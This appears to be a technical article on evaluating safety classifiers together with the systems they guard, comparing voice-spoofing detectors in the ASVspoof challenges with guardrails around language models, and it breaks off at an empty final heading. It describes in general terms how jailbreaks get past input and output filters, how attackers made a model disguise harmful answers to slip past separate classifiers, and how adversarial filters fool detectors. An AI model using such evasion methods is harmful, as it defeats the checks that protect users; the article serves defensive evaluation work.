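# Testing safety classifiers together with the systems they protect, on attacks they have not seen

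## What is a safety classifier, and what does it protect?

A safety classifier is a program that checks what goes into another system, or what comes out of it, and blocks anything that looks like an attack or looks harmful. A bank that lets customers log in by voice can use one to catch computer-generated speech before it reaches the software that recognises the customer. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use classifiers to catch requests for dangerous information and answers that contain it. The classifier is also called a detector, and the system it guards is called the protected system. Speech researchers call their detectors spoofing countermeasures, and a detector around a language model is usually called a guardrail.

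Speech researchers began testing detectors together with the systems they protect earlier than language-model researchers did. They have run the ASVspoof public competitions since 2015. At first the organisers scored detectors alone, but since 2019 they have also counted the errors of the protected system, combining both in a single measure called the t-DCF. The fifth edition had one track for detectors and another for complete systems (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier evaluations of attacks on language models had tested the model alone and ignored the filters that companies place around it.

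### Speaker verification

Speaker verification means deciding from a voice sample whether a speaker is the person they claim to be. A customer first records some speech, a step called enrolment. When someone later calls and gives that customer's name, a program called the verifier scores how alike the voices in the two recordings are. If the score is above a preset threshold, the caller gets access to the account.

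This comparison does not establish that a living person is speaking. In a spoofing attack, the attacker impersonates a particular person by synthesising speech, converting another voice or replaying a recording. Cloning software has made this easy. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a standard research verifier's threshold to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs, using 20 minutes of speech per person. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clones from the least successful program and 82.7% from the most successful.

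The verifier therefore needs a detector, which Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020) describe in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* as a gate in front of the verifier. The detector examines only the new recording, not the enrolled voice, and decides whether a human produced it. If the detector rejects the recording, the attempt ends; otherwise, the verifier compares it with the enrolled voice as before.

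Each attempt to get in is a trial, and trials come in three kinds:

- In a *target* trial, the account holder is speaking.
- In a *nontarget* trial, somebody else is speaking in their own voice. Kinnunen and colleagues call such people casual impostors "who make no effort to fool the ASV system" (ASV is short for automatic speaker verification).
- In a *spoof* trial, the recording is fake speech that imitates the account holder.

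The system should accept only the target speaker. Neither the detector nor the verifier can ensure this alone. The detector cannot distinguish the target from other human speakers, and the verifier may accept a good spoof because it sounds like the target. The bank needs only one of them to stop each impostor, so a spoof that gets past the detector does no damage if it then fails the voice comparison.

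### Language models

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer anyway. Guardrails add checks outside the model, and Xin and colleagues write the full arrangement as a formula, where P is the prompt and LLM the language model:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

An input filter first checks the prompt. If it finds the prompt harmful, the user gets a refusal and the model never receives the request. Otherwise the model produces an answer, which may itself be a refusal, and an output filter checks that answer before the user sees it. A harmful request can therefore be stopped at any of three stages. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with all three. Its output filter first checks whether the model refused and, if so, passes the refusal on to the user.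 If not, it compares the answer with stored examples of answers that past jailbreaks produced.

A single classifier can check both the prompt and the answer. The AI company Anthropic at first used a separate classifier for each, but attackers learned to make the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it.

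The input filter corresponds to the detector in the bank example, and the language model corresponds to the verifier. An everyday request corresponds to a target trial, a jailbreak to a spoof, and an undisguised harmful request, which the model's own training should stop, to a nontarget trial. The analogy is loose in two respects. A verifier only accepts or rejects, whereas a language model writes text, which a further detector can inspect. The organisers of a speech test also know who made each recording, so they can say for certain whether the system erred, but somebody has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful.

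### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold to make a yes-or-no decision. A false rejection blocks a legitimate input, as when a customer is locked out or a harmless question is refused. A false acceptance lets through an input that should have been stopped. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

Suppose a speech detector scores 1,000 human recordings and 1,000 fakes, giving higher scores to speech that seems more human. At a lenient threshold, it might reject 10 human recordings and accept 120 fakes, for error rates of 1% and 12%. At a stricter threshold, it might reject 40 human recordings and accept 40 fakes. Both error rates are then 4%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate, or EER. It summarizes a detector's performance in one number, without requiring a threshold to be chosen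 in advance. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the best detector had an EER of 0.83% on fakes from the same cloning programs that had supplied its training data.

Another common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of attacks the detector catches against the share of legitimate inputs it wrongly blocks. The area is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

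Neither the equal error rate (EER) nor the area under the curve measures how a detector performs at the threshold where anybody would run it. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, considered the EER threshold ill-suited to telephone banking because nearly all callers to a bank are customers. A guardrail with an EER of 4%, run at that threshold, would refuse one harmless prompt in 25. The area under the curve gives weight to thresholds that would block a tenth or half of all legitimate traffic.

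Operators tend to set thresholds by first deciding how many false rejections they can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the developers of Anthropic's first system tried many pairs of thresholds for its two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while holding the complete system's false rejections under fixed limits. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. On a sample of Anthropic's own traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38%, or 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for the successor, or 500 per million.

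### Attack success and the judge

The most common measure of a language model's safety is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that end in a harmful answer. A judge decides which answers count as harmful. The judge may be a person, but more often it is a list of refusal phrases to search for, a classifier, or a second language model with grading instructions.

The pass rate, by contrast, is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, whatever the model then does with them. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that act in a physical environment, measuring how often a malicious instruction gets past the guardrail and, separately, how often the harm occurs. The second rate is typically lower, because agents do not always succeed in carrying out the harmful instructions they receive.

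The judge's own errors can be as large as the effect under study. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated judges on identical model answers. On 520 Llama-3 answers to one type of jailbreak, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite labelled 1.9% of the attacks successful, and OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled 7.7% successful. A human annotator, the paper's first author, labelled 5.0% successful. Most of the extra answers flagged by OpenAI's classifier were refusals, which often named the bomb or weapon in question. The two classifiers also disagreed about whether Llama-3 was safer than the older Llama-2, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

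Success rates differ partly because judges use different definitions of harm. Some count any answer that does not refuse, and others require text that could plausibly hurt someone. The rate also depends on which scores count as a success. When one judge graded answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Even when one judge grades every answer, attack success rates may not be comparable, because the judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two models differ only in this respect, yet their expected attack success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Such differences in accuracy do occur in practice. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers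 a judge missed by up to 0.24. An attack success rate of a few per cent therefore means little without the name of the judge and the rule it applied. Pass rates avoid this problem because they depend only on the guardrail's decision and on knowing that the prompt was an attack.

### The same words with opposite meanings

Speech researchers and guardrail researchers use "miss" and "false alarm" in opposite ways. Speech researchers treat human speech as the "positive" class, the class the system is meant to detect, so a miss means rejecting a genuine speaker and a false alarm means accepting a fake. Guardrail researchers treat harmful content as the positive class, so a miss means letting harmful content through and a false alarm means blocking harmless content.

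| What happens | Plain term | In speech papers | In guardrail papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legitimate input is turned away | False rejection | Miss | False positive |
| An attack gets through | False acceptance | False alarm | False negative, or miss |

"Miss rate" can refer to opposite errors in different fields. Chang and colleagues report an "Input Miss Rate" of 13.7% for GuardrailAgent, meaning that 13.7% of the jailbreaks known to work on the unprotected model got past the input check. In a speech paper, the same rate would mean that the system locked out about one customer in seven. Terms can also be used inconsistently within a single paper. Xin and colleagues define harmful content as the class that the filter flags, yet their formula for the pass rate labels the harmful items that the filter lets through "FP", the usual abbreviation for false positive. "False rejection" and "false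 acceptance" avoid this confusion because they describe what happened to the input, regardless of which class is positive.

### The detector's errors and the system's errors

A detector's EER might mislead because it counts all missed fakes equally, even though some do much more harm than others. Kinnunen and colleagues (2018) imagine a fake recording of very natural speech that doesn't sound much like the customer. The detector will probably let it through, but this does almost no harm because the verifier will reject the voice. Letting through a fake that does sound like the customer does a great deal of harm.

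Verifiers stop many fakes without a separate detector. *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight verifiers from several generations, none trained against spoofs, on 29 spoofing attacks. The average EER on spoofs fell from 36.71% for the oldest verifier to 11.16% for the best. An EER of 11.16% is still far too high for a bank, and far above the same verifier's 0.60% on ordinary impostors in a separate standard test, but it means that a large share of the attacks would have failed without a detector.

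A language model's refusals have a similar effect. In one of the tests by Xin and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation filter checked both prompts and answers and still let through 57% of the jailbreaks that a program called AutoDAN had written for the model Llama-2-7B. But even with no filter, the judge found harmful answers to only 17% of them, so at least 40% of the jailbreaks passed the filter but got no harmful answer. The pass rate therefore makes the filter and model together look much less safe than they were. It would be a better measure of safety for a model that answered every jailbreak.

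Usability also depends on the whole system. A customer whom the detector accepts can still fail the voice comparison, and a harmless question that passes the input filter can still be refused by the model or have its answer blocked. Testing only the detector misses these later rejections. Kinnunen and colleagues (2018) concluded that a detector's EER is "not necessarily a reliable predictor" of how the combined system performs. How well, then, does the detector's own error rate predict how safe and usable the complete system is?

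## How do speaker-verification tests keep attacks unseen?

A detector's error rate means little unless we know which attacks it was trained on and which it was tested on. A detector trained on one speech synthesiser's fakes may recognise new fakes from that synthesiser but miss those from any other. Early studies rarely exposed this weakness because, as *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) explains, researchers mostly worked with their own recordings and a small number of attacks. A bank does not know in advance which method an attacker will use. *STC Anti-spoofing Systems for the ASVspoof 2015 Challenge* (2015) gives this as the motive for the first ASVspoof competition, whose organisers included held-out attacks, which appeared in the test but not in the training data.

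### Known and unknown attacks, 2015 to 2019

The 2015 competition had ten attacks, all synthetic or converted speech. Entrants received labelled recordings of five, S1 to S5, to build their detectors. The test contained new fakes from these "known" attacks and fakes from five "unknown" ones, S6 to S10, according to *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022). Kinnunen and colleagues count 184,000 fakes and 9,404 human recordings in the test. Including both kinds of attack let the organisers see how much worse a detector did on the unknown ones.

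In 2017 the organisers turned to replayed recordings. They returned to synthetic speech in 2019. The training and development data contained six attacks, and this time eleven of the thirteen attacks in the test were new. The other two, as *Spooftral* (2026) describes, used algorithms from the training data, but their builders had trained them on different recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) also lists different speakers for each set, with 20 for training, 10 for development and 48 for evaluation.

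A later experiment by Wang and colleagues, who organise ASVspoof, gives an idea of how much the choice of training attacks matters. They trained the same type of detector on data from different competitions. Its EER on the 2019 test was 11.74% after training on the 2015 data and 6.35% after training on the 2019 data. Both competitions took their human speech from the same studio recordings, so a change in sound quality probably does not explain the gap. Most of the 2019 test attacks were missing from the 2019 training data too, but the newer training attacks prepared the detector for them much better than the older ones did.

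An attack is "unseen" if it is absent from the training data, so its status can change from one year to the next. MaryTTS is an open-source synthesiser that cuts real recordings of the victim into short pieces and joins them into new sentences, a technique called unit selection. It was one of the unseen attacks in 2015. In 2019 the organisers included it in both the training data and the test. In 2024 it was unseen again, and it defeated many detectors.

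### How ASVspoof 5 separates its data

The 2024 ASVspoof 5 challenge used 32 attacks, numbered A01 to A32. Entrants trained their detectors on A01 to A08, the training set, and used A09 to A16, the development set, to compare versions and choose settings. The organisers then scored the detectors on A17 to A32, the evaluation set.

The training, development and evaluation sets have no attacks in common, and the types of attack differ as well. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) points out that the training attacks are all text-to-speech systems, which read typed text in the victim's voice. Voice conversion, which turns one person's recorded speech into another person's voice, first appears in the development set. Only the evaluation set has adversarial attacks, which alter a recording so that a particular detector or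 verifier gets it wrong. Unlike the 2015 test, the evaluation set contains no known attacks. This makes the test more demanding, but nobody can tell from the results how much worse a detector does when an attack is new.

Earlier competitions on synthetic speech used about 100 speakers, most of whom had recorded in a studio. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues took speech from LibriVox, a collection of audiobooks that volunteers read at home on their own equipment. The training set has 400 speakers, the development set 785 and the evaluation set 737. People who build attacks also need speech to train and tune their synthesisers, so the organisers set aside four more groups of speakers for them. No speaker is in more than one of the seven groups.

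A detector can also do well in a test by learning something irrelevant. Two of the evaluation attacks scaled every recording so that its loudest point reached the maximum level. A detector could learn to look for that and would fail as soon as an attacker turned the volume down. Wang and colleagues found five such possible clues: the peak level, the silence at the start, the silence at the end, the total length and the energy. They rescaled and trimmed the development and evaluation recordings until human and fake speech looked alike on all five. They left the training recordings alone, so a detector that picks up such a clue in training gains nothing from it in the test.

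The organisers also compressed many of the evaluation recordings, both human and fake, as a telephone network or an MP3 encoder would. The training and development recordings have no such compression.

Finally, the organisers limited how much entrants could learn from the test itself. During a first "progress" phase, Wang and colleagues let each team submit scores up to four times a day and reported the results on part of the evaluation set. In the final phase, which lasted a few days, each team could make only one submission, and the organisers scored it on the whole set. This prevented teams from trying many detectors and keeping the one that scored best by chance. The progress phase still revealed a little information about the evaluation set, because a team could choose the version of its detector that did best on the recordings used in that phase.

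### Attacks tuned against stand-in systems

Most synthesisers are designed to sound good to human listeners, not to fool a machine as a criminal would want. The organisers assumed that attackers could not get a bank's own verifier and detector but could practise on similar open-source programs. They therefore gave the people who built the attacks a set of stand-in systems.

Two groups of outside experts in speech synthesis built the attacks. The first group made A01 to A08. The organisers trained a stand-in verifier, and trained three stand-in detectors on these fakes. The second group then made the development and evaluation attacks and could test them on the stand-ins through a website. In each round a contributor uploaded up to 500 fakes, received the stand-ins' error rates, adjusted the synthesiser and tried again. The makers of A10 kept the version that the verifier was least able to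 distinguish from the real speaker, and the makers of A11 kept the one that the detectors were least able to identify as fake.

Three of the five contributors raised the stand-ins' error rates in this way. Wang and colleagues describe the use of the stand-ins as modest, probably because each round took effort and it is seldom obvious how to change a synthesiser so that a detector misses its fakes. The tuning is also indirect because the builders never had access to the entrants' detectors, so ASVspoof 5 does not test what happens when an attacker can practise on the real target.

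Seven of the sixteen evaluation attacks apply an adversarial filter to fakes from another attack. The Malafide filter targets detectors. Its designers adjust it step by step to raise the scores that a detector called AASIST gives to fakes from one synthesiser, until AASIST classifies them as human speech. They then apply the filter to every fake from that synthesiser. The Malacopula filter targets verifiers. It works on one victim at a time, bringing the fake closer to a verifier's representation of the victim's enrolled voice. Attacks A18, A20 and A23 use Malafide, A27, A31 and A32 use Malacopula, and A30 uses both.

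The Malafide filter can greatly raise a detector's EER. AASIST had an EER of 16.44% on the synthesiser A17 and 50.02% on A18, which is A17 with the filter added. The EER of RawNet2, a detector that the filter's makers had not targeted, rose from 22.58% to 57.64%. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and a higher rate means that the detector tends to score fakes as more human than the human recordings.

### Detection results

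The organisers provided RawNet2 and AASIST, which had both done well on earlier ASVspoof data, as baselines for detection without a verifier. They ranked entries by the false acceptance rate plus 1.9 times the false rejection rate, at whichever threshold made this sum lowest. A detector that accepts everything scores 1.

| Detector | Training data | EER | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | Prescribed | 36.04% | 0.83 |
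| AASIST (baseline) | Prescribed | 29.12% | 0.71 |
| Best entry, closed condition | Prescribed | 8.61% | 0.24 |
| Best entry, open condition | Outside data and pre-trained models allowed | 2.59% | 0.075 |

The baselines may be better than their results suggest. Like the baselines, two of the three stand-in detectors were RawNet2 and AASIST, trained on the same training set, so some contributors had tuned their attacks against near copies of the baselines. The entrants' detectors were less disadvantaged in this way, and 27 of them beat the better baseline even with the prescribed data.

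Scores on the development set were a poor guide to scores on the evaluation set, although the attacks in both were missing from the training data. AASIST's EER was 17.83% on the development set, 25.28% on the uncompressed evaluation recordings and 29.12% on the whole evaluation set, so the new attacks and speakers raised it more than compression did. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the EER of the detector a Brno University of Technology team entered in the closed condition nearly doubled, from 12.16% on the development set to 23.34% on the evaluation set.

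### Outside data and pre-trained models

In the closed condition, entrants could train detectors only on the ASVspoof 5 training set and use the development set only for checking. In the open condition, they could add outside data and start from a pre-trained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0, which has learned general features of speech from a very large collection of recordings.

Pre-trained models helped a great deal. One team, T47, used none in either condition and had an equal error rate (EER) of 9.18% in both. That put it second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one, where most of the teams ahead of it had used pre-trained models.

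Wang and colleagues created two conditions because it is hard to know what a detector built on a pre-trained model has already encountered. The model might have been trained on the same recordings that the attack builders used to make their fakes. The open condition therefore banned any outside data that shared speakers or recordings with the evaluation set or with the source material for its fakes. Many pre-trained models are trained on Librispeech, which comes from the same audiobook collection as ASVspoof 5, so the organisers removed every Librispeech speaker from the evaluation set. They also banned models trained on the larger Libri-Light corpus because it contains evaluation speakers. Such checks are possible only when a model's developers publish a list of its training data.

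As Wang and colleagues describe it, the rule covers speakers and recordings but not methods of attack. A team could follow it and still train on fakes from a synthesiser that was also used in the evaluation set. Two of the evaluation attacks, A28 and A29, are YourTTS and XTTS, which anyone can download. Some teams in the open condition did generate extra fakes for training, and *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) describes one example. The evaluation attacks were secret, and nothing suggests that any team deliberately chose matching synthesisers. But the rule alone cannot guarantee that all sixteen attacks were new to every detector.

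MaryTTS, labelled A19, was the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition and among the easiest in the open one. Pre-trained models may be better at detecting the joins between pieces of speech, and some teams may also have trained on older ASVspoof data that contained MaryTTS fakes. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Overlap can also help the attacker, though Wang and colleagues found no such advantage for A17. Its synthesiser was trained on public recordings that happened to include 12 of the evaluation speakers. The baseline verifier had a lower EER on fakes of those speakers (42.51%) than on fakes of the others (44.65%), so the overlap did not make the fakes more convincing. Wang and colleagues could check this because they knew what was in A17's training data.

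It has become even harder to certify that attacks are unseen since Wang and colleagues publicly released the whole database in December 2024. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by a company that sells a detector, cites a leaderboard on which four commercial products have EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, far below the competition's best result of 2.59%. Detectors may well have improved that much in two years. But the attacks were unseen only if the developers kept the public recordings, and other fakes from the same synthesisers, out of training, and we can't tell from an error rate whether they did.

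### What counts as a new attack?

ASVspoof 5 uses each attack in only one set, but many of the evaluation attacks are modified versions of development attacks. The table compares AASIST's EER on six of these with its EER on the related development attacks. All figures are for uncompressed recordings, but the two sets have different speakers.

| Development attack | Evaluation attack | What changed | EER, development | EER, evaluation |
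|---|---|---|---|---|
| A09 | A21 | A newer vocoder | 7.14% | 6.63% |
| A10 | A22 | A newer vocoder | 7.15% | 8.05% |
| A16 | A26 | Cleaner training data; background noise added to the fakes | 19.31% | 20.03% |
| A09 | A23 | Malafide filter | 7.14% | 30.02% |
| A12 | A20 | Malafide filter | 78.90% | 30.72% |
| A14 | A28 | Same design, different training data and speaker model | 1.18% | 23.17% |

The vocoder is the part of a synthesiser that produces the final sound. Replacing it, as in A21 and A22, hardly affected AASIST, and neither did the changes to A16, so these three evaluation attacks were hardly new to this detector. Malafide made A09 far harder to detect, as its makers intended, but it made A12 easier to detect. A12 is a simple unit-selection system that AASIST already tended to mistake for human speech.

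The largest surprise is A28. It has the same design as A14, YourTTS, but its developers trained it on different data. AASIST caught nearly all of the A14 fakes but did badly on A28. The change in training data made more difference than a new vocoder did. By the 2019 standard, A28 would not count as new relative to the development set, because *Spooftral* classes an attack as overlapping if it uses a familiar algorithm trained on different data.

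One reasonable definition of an attack family is all the attacks that use the same basic method of synthesis, including versions with a replaced part or an added filter. By this definition, nine of the sixteen evaluation attacks belong to families that are already in the development set:

- A19 and A20 use unit selection, like A12.
- A21, A22, A23 and A31 derive from A09 and A10, which both use a toolkit called ToucanTTS.
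- A26 and A27 derive from the voice converter A16.
- A28 uses YourTTS, like A14.

The other seven come from four synthesisers. A test that kept whole families apart would therefore have four new families, compared with the sixteen attacks that ASVspoof 5 counts as new. The overlap is less serious than it would be with the training set, because entrants in the closed condition could use development attacks only to check and adjust their detectors. But the same group built the synthesisers for both sets and trained most of them on the same recordings.

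Even attacks from different families can share parts. All eight training attacks use the HiFi-GAN vocoder, as do six of the nine evaluation attacks without an adversarial filter. Two more use a vocoder derived from it. The ninth, A19 (MaryTTS), joins pieces of real speech and needs no such vocoder. Detectors in the closed condition may have learned to recognise traces of HiFi-GAN, which would help explain why MaryTTS was the hardest for them to detect.

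Rohdin and colleagues found some support for this idea in the development set. Their detector separated A11, A13 and A14 clearly from human speech, and they suggest that this is because those attacks share parts with the training attacks. It struggled with A12, which shares no parts with them. But shared parts do not help every detector. RawNet2 had an EER of 40.18% on A13.

No definition of a family will therefore predict exactly which attacks a detector will miss. Keeping whole families apart is still useful, because a detector then can't raise its score by catching near copies of attacks it has already seen. Separate error rates for each attack show where the definition fails.

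### The attacks that remain hard

Which attacks are hardest to detect depends on how the detector was trained. In the closed condition, where detectors train only on the prescribed data, the main problem is unit selection, an older synthesis method used in MaryTTS. The XMUspeech team had most trouble with A19 and A20, which both use unit selection. Wang and colleagues found that the easiest attacks to detect in the closed condition were two modern synthesisers, A21 and A29. Unit-selection fakes sound poor, with audible joins between the pieces of speech, so a person might notice some that the detector misses.

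Detectors with pre-trained models have largely overcome this but now do poorly on other attacks. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) reports low error rates on A19 and A20 for a detector with a pre-trained model, but high rates on A24, A28, A30 and A31 in nearly every configuration tested. A28 was also the hardest attack for entries in the open condition. A program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording scored A28's fakes about as high as human speech.

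*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector with an EER of 3.60% on the whole evaluation set. The rate varies widely by attack, from 0.48% on A29 and 0.76% on A17 to 4.97% on A31 and 7.74% on A28. It varies much less by type of compression, from 2.88% to 4.48%. The overall rate describes a mixture of attacks that the organisers chose. A criminal who knew about A28 would use it every time, and the bank would then face an error rate about twice as high.

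Adversarial filters also remain a problem for at least some designs. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a single model that checks both the speaker's identity and whether the speech is fake. The fakes it most often confused with human speech included A19 and six of the seven adversarial attacks.

A28 and A31 are hard in study after study, even though the development set contains attacks of similar design. It contains none similar to A17 and A29, yet these are the easiest for the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder*. A new attack is therefore not always harder than one with a familiar design. Keeping attacks out of the training data stops a detector from memorising them, but the difficulty of the test depends on which attacks the organisers choose.

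The choice of data set matters even more. After the competition, Wang and colleagues asked the five best teams in the open condition to run their detectors on older data, and four agreed. Their EERs were between 3.30% and 4.33% on a sample of ASVspoof 5, between 10.4% and 12.3% on fakes from the 2015 competition, and between 16.27% and 26.63% on those from 2019. The only EER below 10% on any data set other than ASVspoof 5 was 6.85%, which one detector had on a collection of real and fake clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet. The human speech was different too, so new attacks explain only part of the increase. But all four detectors had done well on sixteen held-out attacks, and their EERs still at least doubled on the 2015 fakes, which were nine years old.

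More varied training data did not solve the problem. When the organisers trained one detector on the 2015, 2019 and 2024 training sets together, its EER across fourteen test sets ranged from 1.74% to 26.07%. On the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, its EER was 11.67%, slightly worse than the 10.55% the same detector achieved when trained on ASVspoof 5 alone.

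## How can one number score the detector and the verifier together?

A joint score has to weight each fake that the detector misses by the chance that the verifier will accept it too. Suppose a detector misses 10% of the fakes from a good synthesiser and 10% of those from a poor one, and the verifier accepts 80% of the good synthesiser's fakes and 1% of the poor one's. Then 8% of the good synthesiser's fakes open a bank account, compared with 0.1% of the poor one's, so a missed fake from the good synthesiser should count 80 times as much in the score.

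Kinnunen and colleagues (2018) built this weighting into a measure by extending the detection cost function, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used in its tests of speaker recognition since 1996. The evaluator states in advance how often each kind of trial will occur and sets a penalty for each kind of mistake. The score is the average penalty per trial. NIST's version covers only target and nontarget trials, so Kinnunen and colleagues added spoofs and a detector, and named the result the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF.

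### From four mistakes to one cost

Every trial ends in one of three ways: the detector rejects it, the detector accepts it but the verifier rejects it, or both accept it. There are also three kinds of trial, so there are nine combinations of kind and outcome, four of which are mistakes.

| Kind of trial | Detector | Verifier | Result | How often, among trials of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
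| Target | Rejects | Not used | Customer locked out | R |
| Target | Accepts | Rejects | Customer locked out | (1 − R) · r |
| Nontarget | Accepts | Accepts | Casual impostor gets in | (1 − R) · a |
| Spoof | Accepts | Accepts | Fake gets in | A · s |

R and A are the detector's false rejection and false acceptance rates. For the verifier, r is the share of targets it rejects, a is the share of nontargets it accepts, and s is the share of spoofs it accepts. Multiplying the rates assumes that the detector's and verifier's errors are independent.

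The other five combinations carry no penalty, even when the wrong program stops the impostor, as when the detector mistakes a casual impostor's voice for a fake.

To get the average cost, the evaluator multiplies each row by the asserted prior for that kind of trial (π) and by the cost of the mistake (C). Prior and cost only ever appear as a product, so three weights are enough. With the values that Wang and colleagues chose for ASVspoof 5, they are:

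- T = π_tar × C_miss = 0.9405 × 1 = 0.9405, for locking out customers
- N = π_non × C_fa = 0.0095 × 10 = 0.095, for letting in casual impostors
- F = π_spoof × C_spoof = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, for letting in fakes

The tandem detection cost is then

t-DCF = T · [R + (1 − R) · r] + N · (1 − R) · a + F · A · s

The evaluator sets the priors as in the 2018 paper, choosing a share of spoofs, here 5%, and dividing the remaining trials 99 to 1 between customers and casual impostors. Wrongly admitting one caller counts as much as locking out ten customers.

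The 2018 version of the formula set separate penalties for the detector's mistakes and the verifier's. Kinnunen and colleagues (2020) simplified it to the form above, which penalizes only the mistakes of the whole system, since a customer who can't reach an account is equally inconvenienced whichever program was at fault.

The last term multiplies the detector's misses, A, by s, the share of spoofs that would fool the verifier, so poor fakes count less than good ones. Measuring s requires running the spoofs through the verifier. Where nobody has done so, the 2018 paper suggests assuming a worst case in which the fakes are as convincing as the customer's own voice. A verifier that rejects 1% of customers would then accept 99% of spoofs.

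### When the verifier is fixed

People who build detectors often have no control over the verifier. Entrants to the 2019 competition, for example, supplied only a detector, and the organisers ran it with a verifier of their own. With r, a and s fixed, the formula shrinks to a straight line in the detector's two error rates:

t-DCF = C₀ + C₁ · R + C₂ · A

where

C₀ = T · r + N · a

C₁ = T − C₀

C₂ = F · s

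C₀ is the cost that remains even with a perfect detector. Kinnunen and colleagues call it the "ASV floor". It comes from the verifier rejecting customers and accepting casual impostors.

C₁ is the weight on the detector's false rejections. It is a little lower than T because some of the customers the detector rejects would have failed the voice comparison anyway, and some of the human callers it rejects are casual impostors whom the verifier would have let in.

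C₂ is the weight given to the detector's false acceptances. It rises with the share of spoofs in the traffic, the damage each one does and the share the verifier would accept. If the verifier accepts no spoofs, C₂ is zero and the detector can only do harm. If the verifier rejects every caller, C₁ and C₂ are both zero and the detector has no effect.

The raw cost is hard to read, because its size depends on the priors and costs. Kinnunen and colleagues therefore divide it by the cost of the better of two dummy detectors. One accepts everything, which costs C₀ + C₂, and the other rejects everything, which costs C₀ + C₁. They compare these to a door lock that opens with any key and a lock that opens with none. The divisor is

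C₀ + min(C₁, C₂)

In banking, the dummy detector that accepts everything nearly always has a lower cost than the one that rejects everything, and using it is the same as having no detector. A normalised cost of 1 then means that the detector gives no benefit, and a cost above 1 means that the bank would do better without it.

### One detector, two verifiers

Suppose a detector rejects 2% of human speech and accepts 10% of spoofs. A bank runs it in front of a verifier that rejects 5% of targets and accepts 5% of nontargets. The priors and costs are those of ASVspoof 5. The table gives the cost if the verifier accepts 40% of spoofs and if it accepts 2%.

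| | Verifier accepts 40% of spoofs | Verifier accepts 2% of spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 0.0518 | 0.0518 |
| C₁ | 0.8887 | 0.8887 |
| C₂ | 0.2000 | 0.0100 |
| Cost with the detector | 0.0895 | 0.0705 |
| Cost without a detector | 0.2518 | 0.0618 |
| Normalised cost | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| Normalised cost of a perfect detector | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The detector cuts the cost by nearly two thirds in one bank and raises it by 14% in the other, although its own error rates are the same in both.

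Out of 10,000 calls, 9,405 come from customers, 95 from casual impostors and 500 from people playing fakes. At either bank, the detector locks out about 179 more customers, at a cost of 1 each. Where the verifier accepts 40% of fakes, the detector reduces the number that get in from 200 to 20. That prevents 180 mistakes at a cost of 10 each, saving 1,800. Where the verifier accepts 2%, the detector reduces the number from 10 to 1, saving only 90, which is less than the cost of the added lockouts.

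With these error rates, the detector does more good than harm if the verifier accepts more than about 4% of spoofs. Most verifiers do, and the best of the eight that Jung and colleagues tested had an EER of 11.16% on spoofs. But if a synthesiser imitates its victims poorly, a bank's verifier could easily accept too few of its spoofs for the detector to be worth adding.

The share of spoofs in the traffic matters as much as the verifier. If the verifier accepts 40% of spoofs, the detector's normalised cost is 0.36 when 5% of calls are spoofs, 0.81 when 1% are, and 1.26 when 0.1% are. It reaches 1, the break-even point, at about one spoof in 190 calls. The cost rises because the detector has fewer spoofs to stop but still rejects customers at the same rate.

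A bank in that position could choose a more lenient threshold instead of removing the detector. Most published t-DCF figures are minimum costs, which the evaluator computes at the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. A minimum cost can't exceed 1, because one of the available thresholds accepts everything.

### How the rankings changed

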